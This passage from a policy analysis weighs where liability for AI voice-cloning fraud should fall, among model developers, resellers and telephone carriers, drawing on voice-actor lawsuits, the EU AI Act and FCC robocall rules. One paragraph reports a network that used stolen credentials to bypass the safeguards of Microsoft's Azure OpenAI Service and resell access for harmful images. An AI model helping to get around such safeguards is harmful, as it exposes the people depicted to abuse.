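1. The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
2. The seller took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

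The rule treats raw materials as components too, as Bowbeer (2000), in *Component Suppliers*, points out.

Suppose a scammer uses a voice app to imitate someone's grandson, and the app runs on another firm's model. The developer would say that its model was sound and that the app should have checked for consent. This is a good defense if the model only reads text aloud in stock voices. It is much weaker if the model came with a function that clones anyone's voice from a few seconds of audio, because the dangerous capability was then complete before the app maker touched it.

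The second part of the rule depends on how closely the two firms worked together. According to the Restatement's commentary, neither technical advice alone nor making a part to the buyer's specification counts as substantial participation. Selling API access on standard terms would therefore probably not count, while tuning the model for the app and helping to design its cloning feature probably would. This gives developers a reason not to help with safeguards, because one that helps its customers design a consent check takes on more legal risk than one that sells them access without asking how they will use it.

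Unlike a chain maker, which loses control of the chain when it sells it, a developer that offers its model through an API runs the model again for every clip and can cut a customer off at any time. That control supports a continuing duty. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is much more like the chain maker.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the component rule to suggest factors for courts to consider, including which firm had more expertise, when in the system's development a safety measure would have been most efficient, and whether the supplier should have foreseen the use. All of these would weigh against a developer that sells ready-made cloning to small app makers. They would weigh less against a developer whose general model was retrained for cloning by an app maker, because the app maker added the risky part and knew what it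 was for.

### Voice actors' suits against Lovo and ElevenLabs

Most of the people who have sued voice cloning vendors are voice actors and others who work with their voices. In 2019 and 2020, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to buyers who said the recordings were for internal or academic research. The buyers turned out to work for Lovo, a voice cloning vendor. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), the actors allege that Lovo trained its voice generator on the recordings and sold clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman."

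In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan decided which claims could go ahead:

| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Allowed | The Fiverr messages plausibly formed a contract that limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York right of publicity | Allowed | The law protects living people's voices, and a recognizable clone is enough |
| New York consumer protection law | Allowed | Lovo allegedly misled customers about their right to use the clones commercially |
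| Copyright: use of Sage's actual recording | Allowed | Lovo used it in investor presentations and YouTube videos |
| Copyright: training the model | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The actors had not explained how the training infringed their rights |
| Copyright: the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright protects a recording, but not the sound of a voice |
| Contributory copyright infringement | Dismissed | The actors did not allege that anyone else had copied their original recordings |
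| False association under trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the product itself and did not identify who made it |

The judge also dismissed a fraud claim because it duplicated the contract claim. The fraud claim concerned what Lovo had told the actors, not any fraud by Lovo's customers.

The actors filed a revised complaint at the end of July 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss it, with a hearing set for June 16, 2026. On May 27, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and a trustee sells what it owns, and the judge paused the lawsuit the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo listed $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities. Lovo presumably assigned no value to the actors' claims in the second figure. According to the Miami Herald, the bankruptcy is listed as a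 "no-asset" case, meaning creditors should expect little or nothing. The objection that users cannot pay their victims evidently applies to some vendors too.

*Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* (Pappas, 2024) reports that two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in Delaware in August 2024, alleging that its stock voices "Bella" and "Adam" were clones of theirs. They claimed that the company had misappropriated their voices, violated their rights of publicity and broken copyright rules against bypassing technical locks and removing ownership information. *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they’ve reached a settlement* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) describes the deal, which followed mediation, as the first settlement in any of 48 copyright suits against AI companies. The case closed in November 2025, and because it settled, it sets no precedent for later plaintiffs.

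ElevenLabs faces another suit, filed in May 2026 by broadcasters, podcasters and voice actors against it and eight other companies under an Illinois privacy law. The law requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a voiceprint, the set of measurements that identifies a person's voice. Loevy + Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) argues that the loss is permanent because a person can replace a stolen password but not their voice. In August, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss similar suits by audiobook narrators and others, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

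In November 2026, Elvis Presley's estate sued the AI music generator Suno in California. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the estate and other rights holders accuse Suno of unlawfully using Presley's name, image and likeness and of infringing copyrights. Suno generates songs from users' prompts, so the case may test how far a vendor is responsible for output that a customer requested.

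### Copying a voice and enabling a fraud

All of these suits accuse a vendor of taking or using someone's voice without permission, which is a different wrong from enabling a customer's fraud. A vendor could pay every actor whose voice it used and still sell its tool to a scammer. Conversely, Lovo allegedly copied two actors' voices, but the actors did not accuse its customers of using the clones to deceive anyone.

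The two wrongs also have different victims. When a scammer clones a young man's voice to steal his grandmother's savings, the grandson loses control of his voice and the grandmother loses the money. The lawsuits concern people in the grandson's position, mostly those whose voices the vendor itself copied, and none would make a vendor repay the grandmother.

The closest thing to a case about customers' fraud is a July 2026 request by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, a text-to-speech company in Miami. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) says that its testers used Speechify's software to clone Biden's voice and make it repeat the New Hampshire message.

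The complaint relies mainly on consumer protection law, which avoids the problem of purely economic loss. Under federal law, a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A person who gets a fake call has never dealt with Speechify, so they have no chance to avoid the risk. The complaint also accuses the company of deception, because its software asks users to read a script aloud before it clones a voice but accepts any speech.

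Speechify might argue that Section 230 protects it because its users decide what the voices say. According to the complaint, Speechify is not simply hosting what someone else made, because its own model generates the audio. That is a reasonable argument for a voice generator, although the scammer did write the words. The complaint also cites Speechify's terms of service, which forbid deceptive clones made without consent, as evidence that the company knew about the risk.

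Senator Hassan sent letters to ElevenLabs, Speechify, Lovo and VEED, according to MLex's *US senator writes to AI voice-cloning companies about concerns over scams* (2026). Lovo filed for bankruptcy less than six weeks later. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* calls for investigations and for the FTC to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. So far, no regulator appears to have brought a case against a voice cloning vendor over a customer's scam, and no fraud victim appears to have won one.

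### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and two federal proposals

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, allows a civil suit against anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. A website that offered only unauthorized celebrity voices would probably be covered. ElevenLabs could answer that its main business is narration and dubbing, and that unauthorized clones are a small part of what customers make.

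The Consumer Federation's complaint against Speechify relies on a different clause of the act, which covers anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public knowing that the person has not authorized it. Its main example is Speechify's "Barack Obama Voice Simulator," which the company itself created. Speechify's role in that product is easier to prove than the primary purpose of a general cloning tool, but the complaint then again concerns a vendor's own use of a voice.

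The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right to control digital replicas of one's voice and appearance. Its provision on tools would cover only products that are primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specific people or that have little other commercial use. A general voice cloning tool would usually fall outside the provision, even if its maker did not check for consent.

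Both measures protect the person whose voice someone copied. Even if a court found a vendor liable under the tool provision, the claim would belong to the grandson, and his grandmother would have to rely on another law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft circulating in Congress in late 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect overdue bills, and the agent calls a debtor's mother in the debtor's voice. The deception is an unintended action because nobody asked for it. If a scammer tells the same agent to make the same call, the model is doing what its user intended, so a law about unintended actions would not obviously apply.

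In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan similarly proposes that courts extend negligence law to economic and emotional injuries when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That would help with purely economic losses, but it also fits cases where the model misbehaves better than cases where it obeys a criminal. Liability is easier to justify when the model misbehaves, since there may be no human wrongdoer to blame instead.

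### What a developer can see

The main objection to this argument is that a developer cannot see how people use its model. A plea for bail money, for example, could be part of a scam or a radio play, and the words and the voice may not show which. A developer that sells through an API sees even less, because users reach the model through an app. Some tools convert a caller's speech into another voice during a live conversation, so there is no script to review in advance. The developer of an open-weight model sees none of its use.

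Supporters of developer liability can reply that the most important safeguard, a consent check, does not depend on how a clip is used. The check establishes whether the person agreed to the cloning, and the result is the same whether the clip is for a play or a robbery. Traceability does not depend on the use either, since the vendor records who made a clip without having to judge it. A developer that sells through an API could require both safeguards in its contracts and cut off apps that skip them.

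Developers can also detect some misuse themselves. ElevenLabs could have recognized a sitting president's voice without knowing anything about Kramer's calls. It has since adopted a policy of blocking certain "no-go" voices, and Hassan asked the company in a letter how often the policy works.

The reply is much less convincing for scams that do not copy a real person's voice. The Joint Economic Committee describes scammers who use AI voices to pose as employees of banks and government agencies. The victim has never heard the supposed employee before, so the scammer can use any stock voice, and a consent check would not stop the call. To stop these calls in advance, the vendor would have to judge the script, which is where the objection is strongest, though it could still trace the account afterward.

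The reply also doesn't settle the problem of open-weight models. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a developer that releases its code could meet its duty by using a license that forbids removing the safeguards. They add that removing the safeguards takes some skill, which would stop many casual users. But a criminal group could ignore the license and hire someone with the skill, and the developer would owe the victims nothing because it had met its duty.

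## The case for placing the duty on resellers and deployers

A developer that sells its model through an API often cannot tell who is using it or why. The company that signs up the customer is better placed to prevent misuse because it opens the account, takes the payment, hears the complaints and can refuse service. Supporters of giving resellers and deployers the main duty think responsibility should lie with whoever controls the product and knows the customer.

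### The software industry's version

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group that lobbies for software companies including Microsoft, makes this argument in two papers. The 2026 paper, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, sorts companies by what they know. A developer knows how it built its model but generally not how other companies use it. An integrator, which builds the model into an application, knows what it changed. A deployer knows what it is using the system for and often deals with consumers directly. BSA concludes that the law should fit each company's duties to its role. It cites privacy law, which distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from companies that process it for them.

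BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, published in December 2025, argues against strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. It argues that if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill, it makes no sense to hold the egg vendor liable.

That comparison assumes that the eggs were fine and only the bakery was careless, which is harder to assume of a model with ready-made voice cloning. BSA also objects that products liability can punish a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution. This can happen with manufacturing defects, but the risk-utility test for design defects is close to the standard of reasonable care that BSA recommends.

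Strict liability would cost BSA's members money, and those that develop AI models would benefit if duties moved toward the companies that use the models. But many members also build AI into their own products, so they would take on some of those duties themselves.

A bigger problem is that BSA treats what each company knows as more or less fixed. A company may know little about its customers because it never asked, and a law that excuses ignorance gives it a reason not to ask. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, accepts in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers and deployers know different things, but concludes that both should be accountable. It says developers should tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers should report back on how they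 changed it and what happened when people used it. If the law can require companies to share information like this, ignorance is a weaker excuse.

### A campaign of 100,000 calls

Suppose a developer sells API access to a firm that makes voice agents, which are programs that hold conversations by telephone. The firm sells its service under its own name to a marketing agency. One of the agency's clients then uses it to call 100,000 people, supposedly to offer help with medical bills but really to collect their bank details. Without making special inquiries, the companies would typically know the following:

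| Company | Client's identity | Script | Audio | Calling pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No, only the voice-agent firm's | Yes, as text mixed in with other requests | Generates the agent's speech | No, only how much speech the firm buys |
| Voice-agent firm | Only if the agency supplies it | Yes | Both sides of the call | Yes |
| Marketing agency | Yes | Yes, and may have written it | Can play recordings | Yes |
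| Originating carrier | Usually not | No | Carries it but doesn't normally listen | Yes |

The agency has all four pieces of information, so this argument would place the duty on it first. But the agency is probably the smallest company in the chain, and the client is paying it. The voice-agent firm lacks only the client's identity, and can refuse to start a campaign until the agency provides it.

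The voice-agent firm can also compare what the client said it would do with what it does. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), which four other consumer groups joined, recommend that telephone companies do the same by learning what traffic to expect from their direct customers and investigating when the actual traffic looks different. If the agency described the client as a dental practice sending appointment reminders, the firm should ask about a list of 100,000 numbers across the country before it places any calls.

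The developer's one advantage over everyone else is that it receives requests from all its customers. A scammer could split the campaign among ten voice-agent firms, so that each saw only 10,000 calls. If all ten used the same developer, only the developer would receive the same script from all of them. So although resellers are better at checking a particular client, a developer may be better at noticing that several resellers have the same client.

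### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. In the example, the developer is the provider of the model, and the voice-agent firm is the provider of the system it built on that model. The deployer is either the agency or its client, depending on which runs the campaign.

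A company's role can change. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system is still high-risk afterward.
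3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider is then no longer responsible as the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 covers fewer resellers than it might seem to, because "high-risk" is a legal category for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and influencing how people vote. Ordinary marketing is not on the list, so selling a marketing agent under a new name would not trigger the article. Posing as someone's grandson to scam people is not on the list either. An agency that used the same marketing agent to persuade voters would trigger the third condition, so a European consultant with Kramer's plan might have taken on a provider's duties to manage risks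 and keep records. However, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

Article 50 applies to many more systems, whether or not they are high-risk, and divides the work of labeling between provider and deployer:

| Company | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
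| Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market before August 2 |
| Deployer | Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | August 2, 2026 |

The 2026 amendment also set the later date for existing systems. A company that breaks any of these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

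This division fairly closely matches each duty to the party with the control needed to carry it out. Only the provider can build a mark into everything its system generates, and the deployer knows that a clip imitates a real person and who will hear it. But when the deployer is a scammer, the duty to disclose a deepfake falls on the person least likely to obey it. The provider's mark is also little help during a phone call, because the person answering has no software to read it and telephone audio can defeat a detector, as the fake Biden call showed.

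The duty to tell people that they are talking to AI is more useful here. The voice-agent firm can make its agent say that it is an AI at the start of every call, whatever the client prefers. That would weaken scams that depend on the listener believing the caller is human. It would not have affected Kramer's calls, because he played a recording and nobody was conversing with an AI.

### Usage policies passed down by contract

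Contracts can place similar duties on resellers without new legislation. A developer publishes a usage policy that bans fraud and deceptive impersonation, and its business terms require customers to follow the policy and make sure their own users do. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, let customers build products for other people but apply the company's usage policy to both the customers and their users. The voice-agent firm puts matching terms in its contract with the agency, and the agency does the same with its client. If the client breaks the rules, the agency can drop it. If the agency does nothing, the voice-agent firm can cut off the agency, and the developer can ultimately cut off the voice-agent firm.

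In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim reports that participants in a Singapore discussion of developers' and deployers' responsibilities saw contracts as an increasingly important way to divide risk. Banks negotiate specific terms with AI developers because regulators hold the banks directly responsible when a system fails. A small marketing agency lacks that leverage and can only accept or reject the standard terms. Its contract may therefore reflect who had more bargaining power rather than who could best prevent the harm. Laws such as the Unfair Contract Terms Act, which Norhashim mentions, also limit the use of contracts to escape liability.

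Contracts also generally bind only the companies that sign them. The developer has no contract with the agency's client, and the people who receive the calls have no contract with anyone in the chain. The ban on fraud protects them only if a company enforces it, and every company in the chain earns money from the calls. Some laws require enforcement. One in California requires certain AI companies to revoke the license of a customer that disables their content markings.

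Some resellers never signed a contract. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a network in federal court in Virginia, accusing the network of using stolen customer credentials to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft said the network bypassed the service's safeguards and resold access to people who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

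Microsoft was a reseller in this case, since the service sells access to OpenAI's models. It held the customer accounts, noticed the abuse and went to court, as supporters of this view would expect of the company closest to the customers. But identity checks would not have kept the network out, because it used credentials stolen from genuine customers. Microsoft had to detect the misuse of their accounts, and a small reseller may not have the staff to do that, let alone to pursue people in four jurisdictions.

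### The FCC's proposal for telephone resellers

The telephone network has a similar problem with resale. When a caller buys service from a reseller, the carrier bases its attestation on what it knows about the reseller, because it may know nothing about the caller. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals released in May, calls this a "knowledge gap." Resale also complicates investigations, and *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that most of the FCC's investigations into illegal robocalls have involved resold phone numbers.

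The FCC proposes that the company dealing directly with the end user should choose a call's attestation level, even if that company is a reseller with no network of its own. The carrier would then have to sign the call at that level. The FCC is also considering whether to require resellers to obtain their own signing credentials. Resellers would have to pass the same vetting as carriers, and the industry body that oversees the system could revoke their credentials for abuse.

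In the New Hampshire case, Life would have chosen the attestation for the calls showing Sullivan's number if it counted as a provider of telephone service, but the choice would have stayed with Lingo if Life counted as its end user. Life's classification is not obvious, since the FCC has asked for comments on how to classify dialing platforms and call centers.

Letting Life choose the attestation level might not have helped, since Lingo had relied on Life's own certification of the numbers. A company that gave its carrier a false assurance could just as easily have chosen a false A-level attestation. Life was closer to the customer than Lingo was, yet it had not been careful. The proposal would have made Life directly responsible for the choice, which might have made it more careful.

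Another part of the proposal addresses this more directly by barring a company from giving a call level A just because its customer made a general promise to use only legitimate numbers. Lingo essentially relied on such a promise. The company would need better evidence, such as a delegate certificate, which is a digital credential from the number's issuer showing who may use it. Kramer had no right to Sullivan's number and should not have been able to get a certificate for it.

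The FCC acknowledges that under the proposal a carrier might have to sign a call at level A without knowing whether the caller has any right to the number. At present, a carrier may hire another firm to do the technical work of signing but must decide the level itself. The proposal would take that decision away from carriers for resold calls, so a carrier that distrusted a reseller's judgment could no longer choose a lower level. The FCC has asked whether carriers should still make the final decision.

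### Resellers with little to lose

A reseller with too few assets to pay for all the harm it causes will spend too little on preventing it. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem. Suppose that checking every client would cost a voice-agent firm $20,000 a year. Without the checks, there is a 10% chance each year that a client will run a scam that costs victims $1 million. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the checks are well worth their cost.

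But if the firm has only $50,000, that is the most it can lose. At a 10% chance, its expected loss is $5,000, so it saves money by skipping the checks. As with individuals who cannot pay, larger fines do not change this. The FCC has proposed a base fine of $2,500 a call for carriers that fail to know their customers. If that applied to the voice-agent firm, 100,000 calls would mean a fine of $250 million, but the firm would still lose only $50,000.

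The checks would save the firm money only if it had more than $200,000 at stake. The law could require the firm to post a bond of that size before it opened for business. This would restore the incentive but also keep out honest small firms that could not raise the money.

Exempting small companies would probably make matters worse. In joint comments to the FCC, fifty State Attorneys General (2026) reported that smaller telephone providers had often carried illegal traffic, and argued that scammers would seek out any provider with lighter duties. They also thought many checks were cheap, such as calling the telephone numbers a customer provides, looking up its business registration and reading its website. If so, the $20,000 in the example is too high, and more small firms would find checking worthwhile. At $4,000 a year, even the firm with $50,000 would gain from checking.

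Placing the duty on resellers assumes that their owners want to stay in business. The State Attorneys General describe John Spiller, whom eight states sued in 2020 over billions of illegal robocalls. He agreed to a court order that barred him from the robocall business, then started at least four more companies. At least two of them helped send or route illegal robocalls, and one listed his stepfather, who had no telecommunications experience, as its owner. The attorneys general also report growing use of "shelf companies," which someone registers and leaves inactive for years so that a buyer can appear to have a long history.

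Penalties on a reseller do little to deter an owner who can replace it with another. The company supplying the reseller therefore has to find out who really owns it, which puts some of the duty back on the supplier.

### Long resale chains

If only the last company before the end user has a duty, any reseller can avoid it by adding another company below itself. The voice-agent firm, for instance, could set up a shell company to deal with agencies, and the shell would have the duty but no money. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade group for competitive telephone companies, warns that bad actors already structure their businesses to fall outside the FCC's definition of a voice service provider. It wants the definition to depend on what a company does in the path of a call rather than on the technology it uses.

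The FCC is still asking what duties resellers in the middle of a chain should have, and whether they should be responsible if the company nearest the caller chooses the wrong attestation. Making every reseller responsible for vetting its direct customer would remove most of the benefit of adding a shell company, because the voice-agent firm would be responsible for choosing the shell.

But vetting only direct customers leaves each company dependent on what the next one reports. Suppose each company passes on accurate information about the client 90% of the time. In the example, the information passes from the agency to the voice-agent firm and then to the developer, so it arrives intact 81% of the time. With six steps, the figure falls to 53%. A dishonest company in the middle can reduce it to zero. So the company that deals with the client should keep its own records and give them directly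 to investigators, who would otherwise have to rely on a summary relayed by several companies.

### Checks done by someone else

An honest business that uses several suppliers may have to go through the same identity check with each one. The Cloud Communications Alliance, which represents companies that sell telephone service over the internet, wants providers to be able to use a check that someone else has completed, particularly if an independent party verified it. It argues that this would reduce costs and "compliance fatigue" for legitimate businesses.

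The FCC declined to allow transferable checks for now. Its *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) briefly explains that they could create a loophole and could be as difficult to comply with as the original requirements. Both reasons are plausible. A scammer would need to fool only the most careless provider and could then take the result to all the others. A provider that wanted to avoid this would have to find out whether the earlier check was genuine, thorough and up to date, and by then it might have repeated most of the work.

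The FCC may still allow some outside help. In the same document, it asks whether providers could get information from sources such as credit reports, as banks may when they open credit card accounts. It also asks whether a provider should be safe from enforcement if it uses an accredited company to verify its customers. Such a company could lose its accreditation for careless work, whereas a telephone provider earns money by accepting the customer. But the provider would presumably choose and pay the company, and might prefer one that rarely turned customers away.

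INCOMPAS supports using credible outside data. The National Consumer Law Center opposes promising providers any protection from enforcement, because it thinks they would do the minimum and stop looking for new kinds of fraud. Other companies would go further than the Cloud Communications Alliance. According to TransNexus' summary of the filings, Gigs Wireless wants an exemption when a bank, employer or university has already verified a customer.

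Much of this disagreement comes from treating a customer check as a single task. A client's legal name, registration and owners are the same for every supplier, so all suppliers could rely on one thorough check until the ownership changed. The client's planned message and call volume can change with every campaign. The State Attorneys General want providers to ask for sample scripts as well as identity documents, and only the company handling a particular campaign can compare the script with the calls. INCOMPAS says sophisticated scammers already pass identity checks with legitimately obtained information and begin illegal calling afterward. Kramer would probably have passed one too, since he was a real political consultant and the calling firms knew who he was.

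## The case for placing the duty on telephone carriers

A scammer can switch to another voice cloning tool or hire an impressionist, but still needs a carrier to put a call to someone's ordinary telephone onto the public network. Supporters of a carrier duty argue that a carrier can check who its customer is and whether that customer may use the number displayed, even if it doesn't know which AI model, if any, produced the voice. These checks also help against scams that don't involve AI.

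The FCC takes this position in its 2026 proposal for stricter customer checks. It thinks that keeping illegal calls off the network is the most effective way to protect consumers, and that originating carriers are "best positioned" to do this because they can screen a customer before the first call. Carriers further down the line deal only with the company that handed them the traffic, and they have to pick out illegal calls from a large number of legitimate ones.

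Regulators also have more power over carriers than over most other firms in the chain. The FCC keeps a register of carriers and can order all of them to stop taking calls from one that misbehaves. No American agency can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. But the argument covers only the telephone network, since a scammer who calls from one WhatsApp account to another doesn't need a carrier to originate the call.

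### How call authentication works

The American system for authenticating calls is STIR/SHAKEN, a name that combines the acronyms of two sets of technical standards. It relies on a pair of digital keys. The carrier signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The FCC describes the process for a call that travels over internet-based networks from start to finish:

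1. The originating carrier chooses an attestation level: A, B or C.
2. It creates a small data file, called a PASSporT, containing the caller's number, the attestation level and the carrier's own name, and signs it.
3. It puts the file in the header of the message that sets up the call, along with the location of its public key.
4. Any carriers in the middle pass the header along with the call.
5. The last carrier uses the public key to check the signature. If someone has changed the number since the first carrier signed, the check fails.
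6. The last carrier can then use the result, with other signals, to connect the call, label it as suspicious or block it.

The last carrier also needs to know that the public key belongs to the carrier named in the file. It relies on a certificate, much as a web browser does when it connects to a bank. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions for issuing and revoking certificates. It selects a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, which gives eligible carriers a credential. A carrier presents this credential to one of 11 approved Certification Authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, and a carrier that has lost its credential can't renew them.

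### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows which carrier signed the call and that nobody has altered the number since. At level A, it also records the carrier's claim that the customer has the right to use the number. The signature doesn't cover the voice, so if Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number in his own name, his carrier could correctly have given the fake Biden call an A. A call from a real grandson abroad might reach his grandmother with a C or no signature.

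Some phones show a check mark next to an authenticated number. Someone who has just heard a relative crying could easily take the mark as proof of who is speaking.

An A is weaker evidence than it sounds, even about the number. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells caller identification services, told the FCC that 89.4% of calls from the ten carriers that TransNexus ranked as the biggest sources of robocalls had an A. The figure covers all calls from those carriers, and some robocalls are lawful, such as appointment reminders, so it doesn't measure scams. It also doesn't show how many of the As were false, since a scammer who rents a number properly can get a correct one.

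An A does little to separate good calls from bad if both usually have one. Suppose 90% of calls from reputable carriers also arrive with an A. The last carrier could then infer almost nothing from an A about which group a call came from. A lower level might still be informative, but few suspect calls have one.

Many calls arrive with no signature to check. TransNexus, which sells call authentication software, found in its monthly measurements for 2024 that only about two in five calls still had a signature when they reached the last carrier. One reason is that STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so the signature is usually lost if any part of the route uses older equipment.

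The FCC has proposed ending some exemptions from STIR/SHAKEN and barring carriers from accepting unsigned calls over internet-based connections. For calls that come in from older networks, the proposal would require the intermediate carrier to add a signature. That carrier normally doesn't know the caller, so it could honestly give only a C-level attestation. The signature would help investigators find where a call entered the internet-based network, but it wouldn't show that the caller had a right to use the number. Refusing every call from older equipment instead would cut off honest customers of carriers that haven't replaced it.

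STIR/SHAKEN is more useful for tracing and filtering calls than for reassuring the person who answers. The FCC, citing its 2025 triennial review of the system, says carriers' call-blocking and labeling software draws on the signature data. Even a false A-level attestation identifies the carrier that gave it, which gives investigators a good place to start.

### Customer checks and upstream checks

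Carriers have five other sets of duties besides the signature. The first is the know-your-customer check, which requires an originating carrier to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. The FCC has so far let carriers choose any methods that work.

Carriers in the middle of a route don't deal directly with the caller, so the FCC requires them to know their "upstream provider," the carrier that hands them the call. They must take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that the upstream provider isn't using them to carry a high volume of illegal traffic.

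Both duties require a company to turn away paying business. Numeracle, which sells caller identity services and so has an interest in the matter, told the FCC that carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity." The National Consumer Law Center cited SK Teleco, a carrier that originated scam robocalls. Other carriers learned of its role through repeated tracebacks but kept accepting its calls. They already had enough information to stop, so a duty to gather more wouldn't have helped without a penalty for ignoring it.

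### Traceback, the database and blocking

Traceback starts with a suspicious call that someone has reported or recorded. Investigators ask the last carrier which carrier handed it the call, then ask that earlier carrier the same question, and continue until they reach the source. Each carrier has 24 hours to answer, so tracing a call through six carriers could take six days, although if a carrier signed the call, investigators can skip to that carrier. A family that has wired $20,000 in the meantime probably won't get it back this way, but the scammer may lose access to the network before calling another family.

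The Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in 2021, is the FCC's register of carriers. Each carrier must file its business details, certify whether it has adopted STIR/SHAKEN, and submit a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the database contains more than 11,000 filings. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies in the database, so removing a company effectively cuts it off from the American network. Companies that resell mobile service without a network of their own must also file, as the FCC reminded them in *Mobile Virtual Network Operators (MVNOs) Must File Certifications and Robocall Mitigation Plans* (2026).

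The FCC can also order other carriers to block a company's traffic. It used both powers against the carrier Belthrough in March 2026, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). The blocking order gave carriers immediately downstream up to 30 days to block Belthrough's traffic, while the removal from the database gave every carrier two business days to stop taking its calls. Belthrough had certified under penalty of perjury that it would help the FCC investigate robocalls, and then failed to cooperate. It can return only if two FCC bureaus agree.

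Blocking inevitably stops some honest calls. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 calls are scams, and a carrier's software catches 90% of the scams but wrongly blocks 1% of the other calls. It would block 90 scams and 99 honest calls. Losing a sales call matters little, but one of the 99 might be from a hospital. The FCC's rules therefore require carriers to make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centers and government emergency numbers, and never to block a call to 911 unless they are certain it is unlawful.

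Cutting off a whole carrier avoids having to judge calls one at a time, but it affects all of that carrier's customers. A dental practice using such a carrier would have two business days to find another before its calls stopped going through. That disruption seems justified when nearly all of a carrier's traffic is fraudulent, but cutting off a large carrier with a few bad accounts would do more harm than the scams.

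### The proposed customer checks

The FCC published three sets of proposals in 2026 to strengthen these duties. The first, adopted on April 30, would replace the open-ended customer rule with specific requirements, borrowed largely from banking. American banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number and keep the records for five years after the account closes. The FCC asked for comments on requiring carriers to collect the following:

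| | Every new or renewing customer | Additional requirements for high-volume customers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Name, physical address, government identification number and a second telephone number | Intended use of the service and the internet address the calls will come from |
| Evidence | Supporting records, such as a copy of a government ID | Company formation records, proof of good standing, independent records of the address, confirmation that the telephone number is active, and signs of a real business, such as a website or storefront |

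Carriers would keep these records for four years after the customer leaves. That matches the period in which the government can penalize spoofing and intentional robocall violations.

Much of the evidence on high-volume customers comes from Lingo's 2024 settlement. Lingo agreed to obtain each customer's legal name, place of formation, tax or registration number, address and working telephone number, and the name of its authorized representative. Lingo also had to obtain proof of good standing no more than six months old and verify the customer's type of business.

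These checks would not have exposed the New Hampshire calls, because Lingo's customer, Life, could have produced every document on the list. Identity checks work better against strangers who open an account under a false name and start calling the same day.

The FCC also lists red flags that should prompt a closer look:

- an address that is really a virtual office, a registered agent, someone's home or an unrelated business
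- no visible commercial presence, or a suspicious website, such as a newly created one
- a suspicious or recently created email address
- no registration in the state where the company says it is located
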